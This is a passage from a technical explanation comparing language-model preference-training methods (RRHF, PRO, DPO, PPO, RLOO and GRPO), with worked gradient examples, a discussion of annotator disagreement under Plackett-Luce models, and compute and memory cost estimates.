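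As in RRHF, the SFT term sums over the tokens of the top candidate, while the ranking loss uses averages. In a list of three, the SFT term gives every token of the top candidate a gradient of −0.2. The ranking loss divides each candidate's gradient among its tokens. The top candidate appears in only one contrast, so its total gradient from the ranking loss is at most 1 in size. If it has 100 tokens, each gets a gradient between −0.01 and 0. For long answers, the SFT term therefore does more than the ranking loss to raise the best candidate's probability, at least before the temperature described below is applied.

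### The same three candidates under PRO

The three candidates from the RRHF example had per-token scores of −1.2 for A, −0.9 for B and −1.0 for C, and the reward model ranked them A, B, C. PRO sets A against both others and then B against C:

$$-\log\frac{e^{-1.2}}{e^{-1.2}+e^{-0.9}+e^{-1.0}} = -\log 0.280 = 1.273$$

$$-\log\frac{e^{-0.9}}{e^{-0.9}+e^{-1.0}} = -\log 0.525 = 0.644$$

The loss is 1.917, which means the model gives the order A, B, C a probability of 14.7%, slightly less than the one in six each order would have at random. The most likely order is B, C, A, from highest to lowest score, with a probability of 20.8%.

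In each contrast, the gradient for the best candidate is its probability minus one, and the gradient for every other candidate is its probability. A gets 0.280 − 1, or −0.72. B gets +0.378 for losing to A and −0.475 for beating C, which leaves −0.10. C loses twice and gets +0.82. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so A's score rises a lot, B's rises slightly and C's falls.

| Loss | A | B | C |
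|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Bradley-Terry loss on all three pairs | −1.12 | +0.10 | +1.02 |
| PRO, no temperature | −0.72 | −0.10 | +0.82 |

PRO slightly raises B, whereas RRHF lowers it as much as it lowers C. Song and colleagues attribute RRHF's weaker results on longer lists to its pairwise comparisons, which they think miss the larger differences within a ranking. The middle row of the table suggests that most of the contrast in this example arises because RRHF ignores correctly ordered pairs. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is also pairwise, yet its gradients are much closer to PRO's than to RRHF's. In that loss a correctly ordered pair still contributes, so the comparison of B with C offsets most of the downward push on B.

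The argument about data efficiency needs a similar correction, because PRO makes as many comparisons as a reward model trained on pairs. Song and colleagues count $n-1$ contrasts for PRO and $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons for the reward model, or 3 and 6 for a ranking of four. PRO's three contrasts contain three, two and one losing candidates, which makes six comparisons in total. In either case the model has to compute each candidate's likelihood once.

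The main difference is how the pushes add up. Within one PRO contrast, the downward pushes on the losing candidates sum to less than 1, and the largest share goes to the one the model currently scores highest. Under the pairwise loss, each pair pushes independently, so the top candidate in a list of five can get an upward push of up to 4, against a maximum of 1 under PRO. PRO therefore keeps a long list from overwhelming the rest of the loss.

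PRO's loss also never reaches zero. Scores of −0.90, −0.91 and −0.92 in the right order give a loss of 1.78, barely below the 1.79 for three equal scores, while −0.5, −1.5 and −3 give 0.57. RRHF's ranking loss is zero in all three cases. PRO therefore keeps widening the gaps between candidates that are already in order. Hiss and colleagues found that changing RRHF to widen gaps in a similar way lowered accuracy on arithmetic. But their altered loss pushed equally hard at any gap, whereas PRO's push weakens as the gap grows.

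### The reward-gap temperature

Plain PRO learns only the order, so a response slightly worse than the best one counts as a negative example just as much as a terrible one. If people rank the responses, the order may be the only information available. But Song and colleagues ordered their longer lists, which included responses by Alpaca and ChatGPT, with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. They used its numerical reward $r_i$ for each candidate to vary the strength of the penalty. For evaluation they used a different reward model, with 6.9 billion parameters.

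They divide each score in a contrast by a temperature. For a losing candidate $y_i$, the temperature is $1/(r_k-r_i)$, the inverse of the reward gap between it and the winner $y_k$. The winner takes the smallest temperature among the losers, which belongs to the last candidate in the ranking. Dividing by the inverse of a gap is the same as multiplying by the gap, so the loss is easier to read in this form:

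$$L_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{(r_k-r_n)\,p_k}}{e^{(r_k-r_n)\,p_k}+\sum_{i>k} e^{(r_k-r_i)\,p_i}}$$

The stated purpose is to penalize a slightly worse response lightly and a much worse one heavily.

The reward-gap weighting works with two candidates. Both scores get the same multiplier, so the loss depends on the difference between them times the reward gap. If the two scores are equal, the size of the gradient is half the gap, so a pair with a gap of 2 gets twice the gradient of a pair with a gap of 1.

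With three candidates, it can do the opposite. The figures in the rest of this analysis are hand calculations from the published formula; Song and colleagues do not report them. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example. The contrast of A with the other two multiplies A's score by 2, B's by 1 and C's by 2, which gives −2.4, −0.9 and −2.0, and probabilities of 14%, 64% and 21%. The push on a losing candidate is its probability times its reward gap, so the push is 0.64 on B and 0.43 on C, even though C's reward is twice as far below A's.

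This happens because log-probabilities are negative. Multiplying C's score by a larger gap makes it more negative, so the loss treats C as a response the model is already unlikely to write. If the gap is $g$ and the size of the score is $|p|$, the push on a losing candidate is proportional to $g\,e^{-|p|g}$, which rises until $g = 1/|p|$ and then falls. The actual push peaks at a somewhat larger gap because the sum in the denominator also shrinks. In the next table, A's reward stays at 2 and B's at 1, and only C's changes.

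| C's reward | Push down on B, contrast with A | Push down on C, contrast with A | Push down on C, whole loss | Push up on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.19 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| −1 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 2.83 |
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 1.45 | 3.92 |
| −3 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 1.69 | 4.97 |

As C gets worse, the contrast with A almost stops penalizing it and shifts the penalty to B, whose reward has not changed. The loss as a whole still pushes C down harder, because the contrast between B and C has only two candidates and works as intended. In this example, the temperature therefore achieves its purpose for C through the recursion, despite the contrast with A.

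The largest effect is on A, whose upward push grows almost in proportion to the widest gap in the list. This resembles a heavier SFT term, and Song and colleagues note that the SFT term acts much like the temperature by giving the best response more weight.

Each contrast would behave as described if the loss multiplied the reward gap by the difference between the loser's score and the winner's, because the sign of the scores would no longer matter. In the example, B would get a push of 0.35 and C one of 0.78. Whether this would train a better model is an open question.

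The size of the problem depends on the scale of the rewards. With rewards of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, the contrast with A pushes C down by 0.13 and B by 0.08. C is pushed down more than B, as it should be, because the gaps are well below $1/|p|$. PRO is therefore more sensitive to the reward model than RRHF is. Adding a constant to all the rewards still changes nothing, but multiplying them by ten changes the balance between the candidates and the weight of the ranking loss relative to the SFT term. Anyone who swaps in a new reward model would have to check the scale of its rewards.

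In practice, the temperature made little difference as long as the SFT term was present. Song and colleagues removed it and compared the evaluation reward, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training lists | With temperature | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Two HH-RLHF responses | 55.35 | 55.04 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + Alpaca | 58.72 | 58.40 |
| Two HH-RLHF responses + ChatGPT | 67.97 | 68.40 |

They describe this as a slight improvement overall, though the temperature lowered the score on the lists with ChatGPT's responses. Gains and losses of less than half a point could easily be noise. The temperature mattered far more when they also removed the SFT term, where it affected stability.

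Song and colleagues also use the reward model to extend PRO with a method they call self-bootstrapping. They split the training data into parts. Before training on each part, they have the current model generate a new response to every prompt in it, use the reward model to score the response and place it in the ranking, and then train with PRO on the longer list. The simple version overfit the reward model, so they kept new responses out of the top rank. Even then, self-bootstrapping lowered the evaluation reward on two of the three training sets and raised it slightly on the one with ChatGPT's responses.

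### One set of scores for everyone

The Plackett-Luce model gives each response a single score that holds for everybody who ranks it, even though people often disagree.

Plackett-Luce scores can hide disagreement among annotators. Suppose half of them rank three answers as short, medium, long, and the other half rank them as long, medium, short. The best-fitting scores give the medium answer a 41% chance of coming first, although nobody ranked it first, and give the short and long answers 29% each. Under this model, each of the two rankings has a probability of about 17%, when its true share is 50% and pure guessing would give 16.7%. The medium answer may be a sensible compromise for an assistant that has to serve everyone, but we can't tell from the fitted scores whether it was a compromise or a favourite.

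Nagpal describes the same limit using survival analysis, showing that the Plackett-Luce formula is identical to the one statisticians use to fit the Cox proportional hazards model. This model usually describes the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. Here the quality a person sees in a response, such as a rating on a five-point scale, takes the place of time. The hazard rate is the rate at which ratings fall at a certain level among those at least that high. The Cox model requires the ratio between two responses' hazard rates to be the same at every level, so one response must be more likely than the other to exceed any given rating. An answer that half of the annotators love and the other half hate breaks this condition when it is compared with one that everybody finds acceptable. Nagpal concludes that the model will probably mis-estimate preferences on polarizing subjects.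 The argument is mathematical, and the note includes no experiment to measure the size of the error.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, cite two arguments from the same year that no single reward function can fit diverse preferences, one of which gives a lower bound on the mismatch. They add that RLHF can erase minority preferences even with a perfect reward model. If 51% of people prefer one answer, the policy that maximizes the reward with no penalty always gives that answer.

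PRO would avoid this outcome if it learned directly from people's rankings. With a 51 to 49 split in the data, the best-fitting gap between the two per-token scores is only 0.04. But on its longer lists, PRO learns from a reward model's rankings, which put the same two answers in the same order every time. A narrow majority then has the same effect as a unanimous one, and the plain ranking loss keeps widening the gap between the answers' scores. The temperature softens this effect because, when a pair's scores are equal, it makes the push to separate them proportional to the reward gap. The reward model has already lost the disagreement among people, because it learns one score per response from everybody's comparisons.

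One way to keep the disagreement is to fit several Plackett-Luce models at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, assume $k$ groups, each with its own scores and its own share $\alpha_c$ of the rankings. The probability of a ranking $\sigma$ is then a weighted average:

$$P(\sigma) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\sigma)$$

The training procedure, expectation-maximization, doesn't require knowing in advance who belongs to which group. It uses the current models to estimate how likely each ranking is to come from each group, then updates each group's model on the rankings, weighted by those estimates, and repeats. Each group's model is an adapter, a small set of extra weights on top of a shared language model. The groups can be different populations of annotators or different standards of judgement. On UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately on several criteria,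 Li and colleagues found that helpfulness scores barely differed between the responses ranked best and worst for truthfulness.

Identifying such a mixture requires long rankings. Suppose half of the annotators rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. Any two or three of the responses appear in the same orders, equally often, as they would if the two groups' rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Only rankings of all four can distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues, adapting a theorem from 2016, state that for $k$ groups and rankings of length $m \le 2k-1$, there are always different mixtures that produce identical data. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four responses, and three groups need at least six. In a test on synthetic data with a small Qwen model, group assignments based on pairwise comparisons were no better than random once there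 were three or more groups. By this standard, HH-RLHF's pairs are too short to identify even two groups reliably, and PRO's longest lists, with five responses, are too short to identify more than two.

Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings without more annotation by having the base model write additional responses, which they place, unranked, below all the responses that annotators ordered. When they checked this placement on UltraFeedback, over 81% of the added responses scored below the existing ones, and none came in the top two. They prove that the groups become identifiable if there are at least as many added responses as groups and their scores are all different. The proof assumes that annotators chose their top responses from the whole extended list. In the actual data, annotators never saw the added responses, and the method puts them last for every group, so the guarantee doesn't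 apply exactly.

Longer rankings and several groups also multiply the computation, because each group's model must score every response. To save time, the method computes exact scores for a few responses and estimates the rest from the gradients of those scores. The estimates were within 5% on models of up to 34 billion parameters, and the method cut running time and memory use by up to a factor of three.

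On UltraFeedback and PERSONA, a dataset of diverse preferences, MoPLEx improved the accuracy of group assignment by an average of 43.7% and the accuracy of predicted rankings by 15.2%, compared with a single Plackett-Luce model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. These figures measure how well the method recovers preferences, not whether people in each group would prefer the answers its adapter generates. MoPLEx scores responses relative to a frozen reference model, as DPO does, instead of using PRO's per-token scores. A developer would still have to decide which group's adapter to use for each user.

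## The case for PPO and the case for pairwise DPO

RRHF and PRO learn about each prompt only from a list of candidate responses, which becomes outdated as the model improves. In RRHF's main experiment, the candidates had an average reward of −1.30, while the trained model scored −1.02, so by the end of training the model was learning from answers that were on average worse than its own. PPO avoids this by getting feedback on answers sampled from the current model.

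### What PPO offers

Fresh samples also let a model find good answers that aren't in the training data. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites this as one reason why models trained with a reward model and reinforcement learning usually do better than models that stop at SFT. RRHF has less room to do this because its results stay close to the best candidates on its lists. Yuan and colleagues concede that online sampling may be able to reach better results. Their online version of RRHF, with a KL penalty added, reached a reward of −0.86, compared with −0.96 for their best run with a single round of sampling before training. But the penalty required a reference model and a coefficient, which they had set out to avoid.

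PPO also uses the size of the reward. Its update for a response grows with the gap between the reward the response earned and the reward expected for that prompt, so a response that scores close to the expected reward has little effect and a clear failure has a large one. RRHF uses only the order of the rewards. PRO's temperature also uses the reward gaps, so this is mainly an advantage over RRHF and over PRO without the temperature. The argument also assumes that the gaps are accurate. If a response exploits an error in the reward model and scores 10 where its rivals score 1, PPO reinforces it very strongly, while RRHF can only rank it first.

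PPO needs only prompts, because the model writes the responses and the reward model scores them. Xu and colleagues count this among its main advantages over DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, acknowledge the difference. In their summarization experiments, PPO trained on extra Reddit posts that had no preference labels, and DPO could not use them. PPO's advantage is smaller over RRHF and PRO, which can use unlabelled prompts once a reward model or another language model ranks the candidate responses. Wombat's training prompts, for example, had no human preference labels.

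The KL penalty is the part of PPO that RRHF and PRO most clearly lack. PPO applies it to every response the model samples during training, so it penalizes drift from the reference model even in responses that no dataset contains. For example, if the policy gives a response a log-probability of −10 and the reference model gives it −30, the log-ratio is 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the response loses 2 points of reward. The SFT term in RRHF and PRO trains the model on one response per prompt and doesn't directly limit drift in its other responses.

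### PPO without the value model

None of these advantages depends on PPO's value model. Later online methods dropped it and computed their baseline from other answers to the same prompt, as RRHF had done offline.

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO guards against unstable updates, which are mostly not a problem for language models. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a random policy, and one large, noisy update can ruin it. A pretrained and fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier. In their PPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with HH-RLHF, the reward was higher when the advantage estimates relied less on the value model's predictions and more on the reward actually received. Removing PPO's limit on each update did no meaningful harm, since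 on average the limit affected less than 5% of the loss in a batch. These results compare reward-model scores during training, and the team was proposing its own alternative to PPO.

Their alternative is REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which adapts a much older algorithm. It treats the whole response as a single action. For each prompt the model writes $k$ responses, and the baseline for each one is the average reward of the others:

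$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big]\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of $y_i$ minus the KL penalty, and $\nabla\log\pi(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $y_i$ more likely. Every token in a response gets the same weight, as in RRHF, so the earlier objection that RRHF cannot treat a good opening and a bad ending differently also applies to RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues think RLOO loses little by this, because the reward model scores only complete responses and PPO has no true reward for any token before the last.

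A little algebra turns the RLOO formula into a sum over pairs:

$$\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}(R_i-R_j)\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j\mid x)\big)$$

In RLOO, each pair raises the likelihood of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, as a misordered pair does in RRHF. RLOO weights this update by the reward gap, while RRHF gives every misordered pair a weight of 1. RLOO also counts pairs that the model already orders correctly, and it uses the total log-probability instead of the per-token score. With fixed candidates, updates that never stopped could lower the likelihood of a bad response without limit. In RLOO the updates fade because a response that becomes unlikely stops appearing in the samples.

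Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That paper gives two reasons for removing the value model. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to a question and standardizes their rewards:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

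Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When the reward covers only the finished answer, every token of answer $i$ gets this value as its advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on each step but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, where it does not complicate the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* also points out that the group comparison suits reward models because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

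Dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO learns from the size of the reward. The next table shows the weight each method puts on three responses, A, B and C, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Rewards of A, B, C | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | +1.5, 0, −1.5 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 2, 1.9, −3 | +2.55, +2.4, −4.95 | +0.73, +0.69, −1.41 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0 | +0.015, 0, −0.015 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

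RRHF's loss is the same in all three rows. RLOO preserves the size of the reward differences, so the third row has almost no effect on the model. GRPO keeps only the relative spacing of rewards within the group. It treats A and B in the second row as nearly equal, which RRHF cannot do, but it updates the model as strongly for the trivial differences in the third row as for the real ones in the first.

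Standardizing helps when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in a group of 64 is correct, it gets a weight of +7.9 and each of the others gets −0.13. If half are correct, the weights are +1 and −1. A rare success on a hard problem therefore produces a strong signal, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also points out. A group with only wrong answers provides no signal, which is one reason to sample many. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with a KL coefficient of 0.04, and raised accuracy on a competition-level test from 46.8% to 51.7%.

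*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO with prompts for coding, writing, role-playing and question answering as well as mathematics.

Both RLOO and GRPO keep PPO's fresh samples and its ability to train on prompts without labelled responses, but the KL penalty is not always kept. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses GRPO with the penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it, although both use a rule-based program to check answers. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there may be less need to stay near the reference model. This would not carry over to open-ended dialogue, which has no such checker.

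### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO takes the opposite route from RLOO and GRPO. It gives up online sampling and keeps PPO's objective, which is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that this objective has an exact solution. For a single response, the quantity that PPO averages can be rewritten as one logarithm:

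$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = -\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum $Z(x)$ makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

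Averaged over the policy's responses, the objective then equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

In a toy example, a prompt has only three possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and $\beta = 1$, then $Z$ is 4.71 and the best policy gives them 78%, 17% and 4%. With $\beta = 10$ the penalty is much stronger, and the best policy gives them 53%, 29% and 18%.

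For a real prompt nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible text. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The unknown term depends on the prompt but not on the response. In the toy example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios of the three answers are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is 1.55 below the answer's reward, and 1.55 is $\log Z$. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when both responses answer the same prompt, $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. What remains depends only on the policy and the reference model. With the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, each response gets the score

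$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that these scores imply:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\!\left(1+e^{\,s(y_l)-s(y_w)}\right)$$

Training a reward model minimizes the same expression, except that DPO computes the reward from the language model itself.

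The cancellation also means that DPO needs no baseline, so it avoids a source of trouble in PPO. Rafailov and colleagues show that the normalizing term acts like a value function. Leaving it out of PPO does not change the best policy but can make the updates very noisy, and learning it with a value model is difficult.

### What a stated objective adds

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss also maximizes the KL-penalized reward. Compared with the reference model, the trained model's odds of writing one response instead of another should change by a factor of $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is the reward gap between them. A gap of 1 with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds by 7.4.

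RRHF has no such statement, only the experimental finding that its results resemble those of best-of-n. PRO has a statistical objective, the likelihood of a Plackett-Luce model. But because it fits per-token scores, even a perfect fit would not give the model's odds of writing a given response.

DPO's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, and a finite dataset doesn't determine how the policy treats other responses. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can reach by maximizing a learned reward are a proper subset of those that minimize DPO's loss. Their proof that the subset is proper uses a response to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero. Real language models give every text some probability, so the formula for $r$ above turns any DPO solution into a reward function whose best policy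 is that solution. The two sets of policies are therefore the same if the reward model can represent any function.

The worry behind the theorem still applies after this correction. DPO can raise the probability of an unseen response from one in a billion to one in ten without any evidence that the response is good. PPO would do the same only if a separately trained reward model gave that response a reward high enough to outweigh $\beta$ times a log-ratio of about 18. Reward models do make errors on unfamiliar text, but this one would have to be large.

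The reference model also has to suit the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the responses. When it is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as both the reference and the starting point for training.

### The ranking version, and how PRO differs from it

The appendix to the DPO paper extends the loss to rankings of any length. Number the candidates from best to worst, write $s_i$ for the DPO score $s(y_i)$, and put these scores into the Plackett-Luce model:

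$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\log\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n}e^{s_i}}$$

The normalizing constant cancels here too, because each true reward is $s_i + \beta\log Z(x)$ and so every exponential in a fraction has the same factor $Z(x)^\beta$. With two candidates, this loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

The formula is also PRO's, with $s_i$ in place of the per-token score $p_i$. Song and colleagues say that they and the DPO team worked independently. Four changes turn the ranking version of DPO into PRO:

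- PRO drops the reference model. Its score is based on $\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ alone, so a response that was already likely before training starts with a high score.
- It divides by length, where DPO multiplies by $\beta$. If every candidate had 100 tokens and the reference model found them all equally likely, PRO without its temperature would be identical to the ranking version of DPO with $\beta = 0.01$. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 5 in their experiment on film reviews, so by this measure PRO's implied penalty is very weak.
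- It adds the SFT term, which has to do the work of holding the model in place. DPO has no such term, though its reference model may come from fine-tuning on preferred responses.
- It adds the reward-gap temperature. With two candidates, the reward gap takes over the role of $\beta$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the temperature as scaling the gap between the responses' probabilities to the difference in their rewards, which is accurate for pairs but not always for longer lists.

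PRO's first two changes also break the derivation. Because PRO drops the reference model and uses a different divisor for each candidate, $p_i$ no longer equals the reward in any KL-penalized objective, even up to a constant for each prompt.

### The same three candidates under DPO

The three candidates from the earlier examples had log-probabilities of −12 for A, −18 for B and −40 for C, and the reward model ranked them A, B, C. When DPO training begins, the trained model is a copy of the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and the candidates have equal scores. Whatever order the candidates are ranked in, each pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the full ranking has a loss of $\log 3 + \log 2$, or 1.79. RRHF's ranking loss starts at 0.5 and PRO's, without the temperature, at 1.92. If the reward model had ranked the candidates B, C, A, the order of their per-token scores, RRHF's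 loss would start at 0 and PRO's at 1.57.

Suppose training raises A from −12 to −10, leaves B at −18 and lowers C from −40 to −44. With $\beta = 0.5$, the DPO scores become 1, 0 and −2. The per-token scores become −1.0, −0.9 and −1.1.

| Ranking loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ranking version | 1.79 | 0.48 |
| RRHF | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| PRO, no temperature | 1.92 | 1.70 |

DPO's loss has fallen by almost three quarters because A's likelihood has risen relative to B's since the start of training. Under RRHF and PRO, A is still too unlikely, because its per-token score remains below B's. Their losses depend on the likelihoods themselves, which reflect many things besides quality, such as how common the words are. RRHF's ranking loss requires a good answer in unusual words to score higher than a bland one, whereas DPO only requires the good answer to gain more. However, DPO can preserve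 the reference model's faults. If that model writes a bad answer far more often than a good one, even the best policy may continue to do so when the penalty for departing from the reference model is strong.

The first update has a similar direction in PRO and the ranking version of DPO. The gradients on the scores of A, B and C are −0.72, −0.10 and +0.82 in PRO, and −0.67, −0.17 and +0.83 in DPO. The methods differ in how they handle length. PRO divides each response's gradient among its tokens, so each of C's 40 tokens gets 0.02 and each of A's ten gets 0.07. DPO applies the whole gradient, times $\beta$, to every token, so each token of C gets 0.42 and each token of A gets 0.33. DPO therefore pushes much harder in total against a long rejected answer.

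### The four methods side by side

The table describes each method in its standard form, with DPO trained on pairs.

| | PPO | RRHF | PRO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score used | Reward model's score minus the KL penalty | Per-token score | Per-token score, divided by a temperature if rewards are available | Log-probability relative to the reference model, times $\beta$ |
| Type of comparison | Expected reward after each token against the value model's baseline | Every pair, but only misordered pairs count | Each candidate against all those ranked below it | One preferred response against one rejected response |
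| What holds the model in place | KL penalty on fresh samples and a limit on each step | SFT term | SFT term | Reference model inside the score, on the dataset's responses only |
| Source of responses | The current model, during training | Any source, usually collected before training | Any source, usually collected before training | Preference pairs collected before training, ideally from the reference model |
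| Reward model needed? | Yes | Only if people or another model do not rank the candidates | Only for the temperature, or if people do not rank the candidates | No |

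## Cost and simplicity compared with PPO

RRHF and PRO were proposed as methods that need fewer models, less code and fewer settings than PPO. Yuan and colleagues gave figures for part of this claim. RRHF trains with one or two models in memory, while PPO uses four. Its training code adds 30 lines to Alpaca's SFT script, while their PPO baseline followed trlX, a reinforcement learning library. Sampling the candidates took 4 to 6 hours on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs, and training took another 4 to 6 hours, for a total of 64 to 96 GPU-hours. When they sampled from the model during training instead, a run took about 30 hours, or 240 GPU-hours.

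The RRHF paper does not report how long PPO took. Its figure of 30 hours for online RRHF can't be used as an estimate, because the paper describes online RRHF as slower than PPO. Online RRHF samples several responses to a prompt each time it trains on that prompt, while PPO samples one. Song and colleagues argue for PRO by counting contrasts, but they report no GPU count, running time or memory use.

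### What the figures leave out

The 30 lines of code cover only training. Generating the candidates, scoring them and assembling the lists takes additional code. Both teams used ready-made reward models, so neither had to train one, but PPO also needs a reward model.

Wombat's training took only 4 hours on eight A100s, not counting the time Yuan and colleagues had spent collecting about 104,000 responses and 52,000 sets of ratings from ChatGPT. The PRO training set has about 161,000 prompts, so adding one ChatGPT response to each takes 161,000 requests to a paid service. Adding three responses to each, as in the longest lists, would take about 482,000 requests for the whole set. A reward model then has to score every candidate.

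Song and colleagues reply that lengthening the lists is easier than writing new prompts if a good reward model is available. They also point out that PRO combines SFT and preference training in one stage, while RLHF needs an SFT stage before reinforcement learning.

### The cost of one prompt

During training, a forward pass computes the log-probabilities of a response, and a backward pass computes how each parameter should change. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so a forward pass alone takes about a third of the compute of a training pass, meaning one forward and one backward pass together.

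Generating a response is slower than training on one, because the model has to produce its tokens one after another. In Yuan and colleagues' main setup, generating four candidates per prompt took about as long as training for three epochs (runs through the whole dataset) on all six, or 18 training passes. Generating one response therefore took about as long as 4.5 training passes.

The next table applies these compute figures to a prompt with six candidates, four of them generated. It assumes that all the models are the same size and that PPO uses each sampled response for one update.

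| Method | Done once and stored | Repeated every epoch | Cost of three epochs, in training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF or PRO | 4 generations, 6 reward-model forward passes | 6 training passes | 38 |
| DPO on one ready-made pair | 2 reference-model forward passes | 2 training passes | 7 |
| DPO on all 15 pairs, one pair at a time | 4 generations, 6 reward-model and 6 reference-model forward passes | 30 training passes | 112 |
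| DPO on all 15 pairs, grouped by prompt | The same | 6 training passes | 40 |
| PPO | Nothing | 1 generation, 3 forward passes (reward, reference and value models), 2 training passes (policy and value model) | 23 |

For $k$ candidates, RRHF and PRO need $k$ training passes per epoch. DPO needs $k(k-1)$ if it processes each pair separately, because each candidate appears in $k-1$ pairs. Code that groups the pairs by prompt computes each candidate's likelihood only once.

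The offline methods can store the frozen models' outputs, because the candidate responses never change and each response needs only one number from each frozen model. Every method has to recompute the trained model's likelihoods after each update, because the update changes them. PPO can reuse a reward for several updates on the same response, but in the next epoch it samples new responses and has to score them.

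By this count, RRHF takes more computation than PPO. Three epochs of RRHF with six candidates take as much computation as about five epochs of PPO. This result changes little with the amount of computation assumed for generation. According to OpenRLHF, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, generation takes up 80% of the time in RLHF. At that share, the same RRHF run would match about four and a half epochs of PPO.

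PRO seems to need less compute as Song and colleagues ran it. They trained for two epochs, often on three candidates. If one of the three came from Alpaca, the whole process would take about 11 training passes per prompt, roughly the same as one and a half epochs of PPO. DPO on an existing pair of responses takes even less compute. Much of the saving in both cases comes from using existing responses.

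A count of passes ignores the time lost in switching between generation and training, which Yuan and colleagues list among the drawbacks of online sampling. They report about 30 hours for three epochs of online RRHF, while the same times per pass predict about 21, which suggests how large that loss is. If PPO lost time in the same proportion, three epochs would take about 9 hours, within the 8 to 12 hours that RRHF took. These are estimates from rounded figures, and they depend most on the number of epochs PPO needs.

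### Memory

RRHF's advantage in memory is clearer, though PPO needs less than four times as much. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Training it with Adam, the usual optimizer, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, which brings the total to about 56 GB. PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen ones in memory, so it needs 140 GB. RRHF and PRO need 56 GB. DPO needs 70 GB, or 56 GB if it stores the reference model's log-probabilities beforehand. These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that a forward pass keeps for the backward pass.

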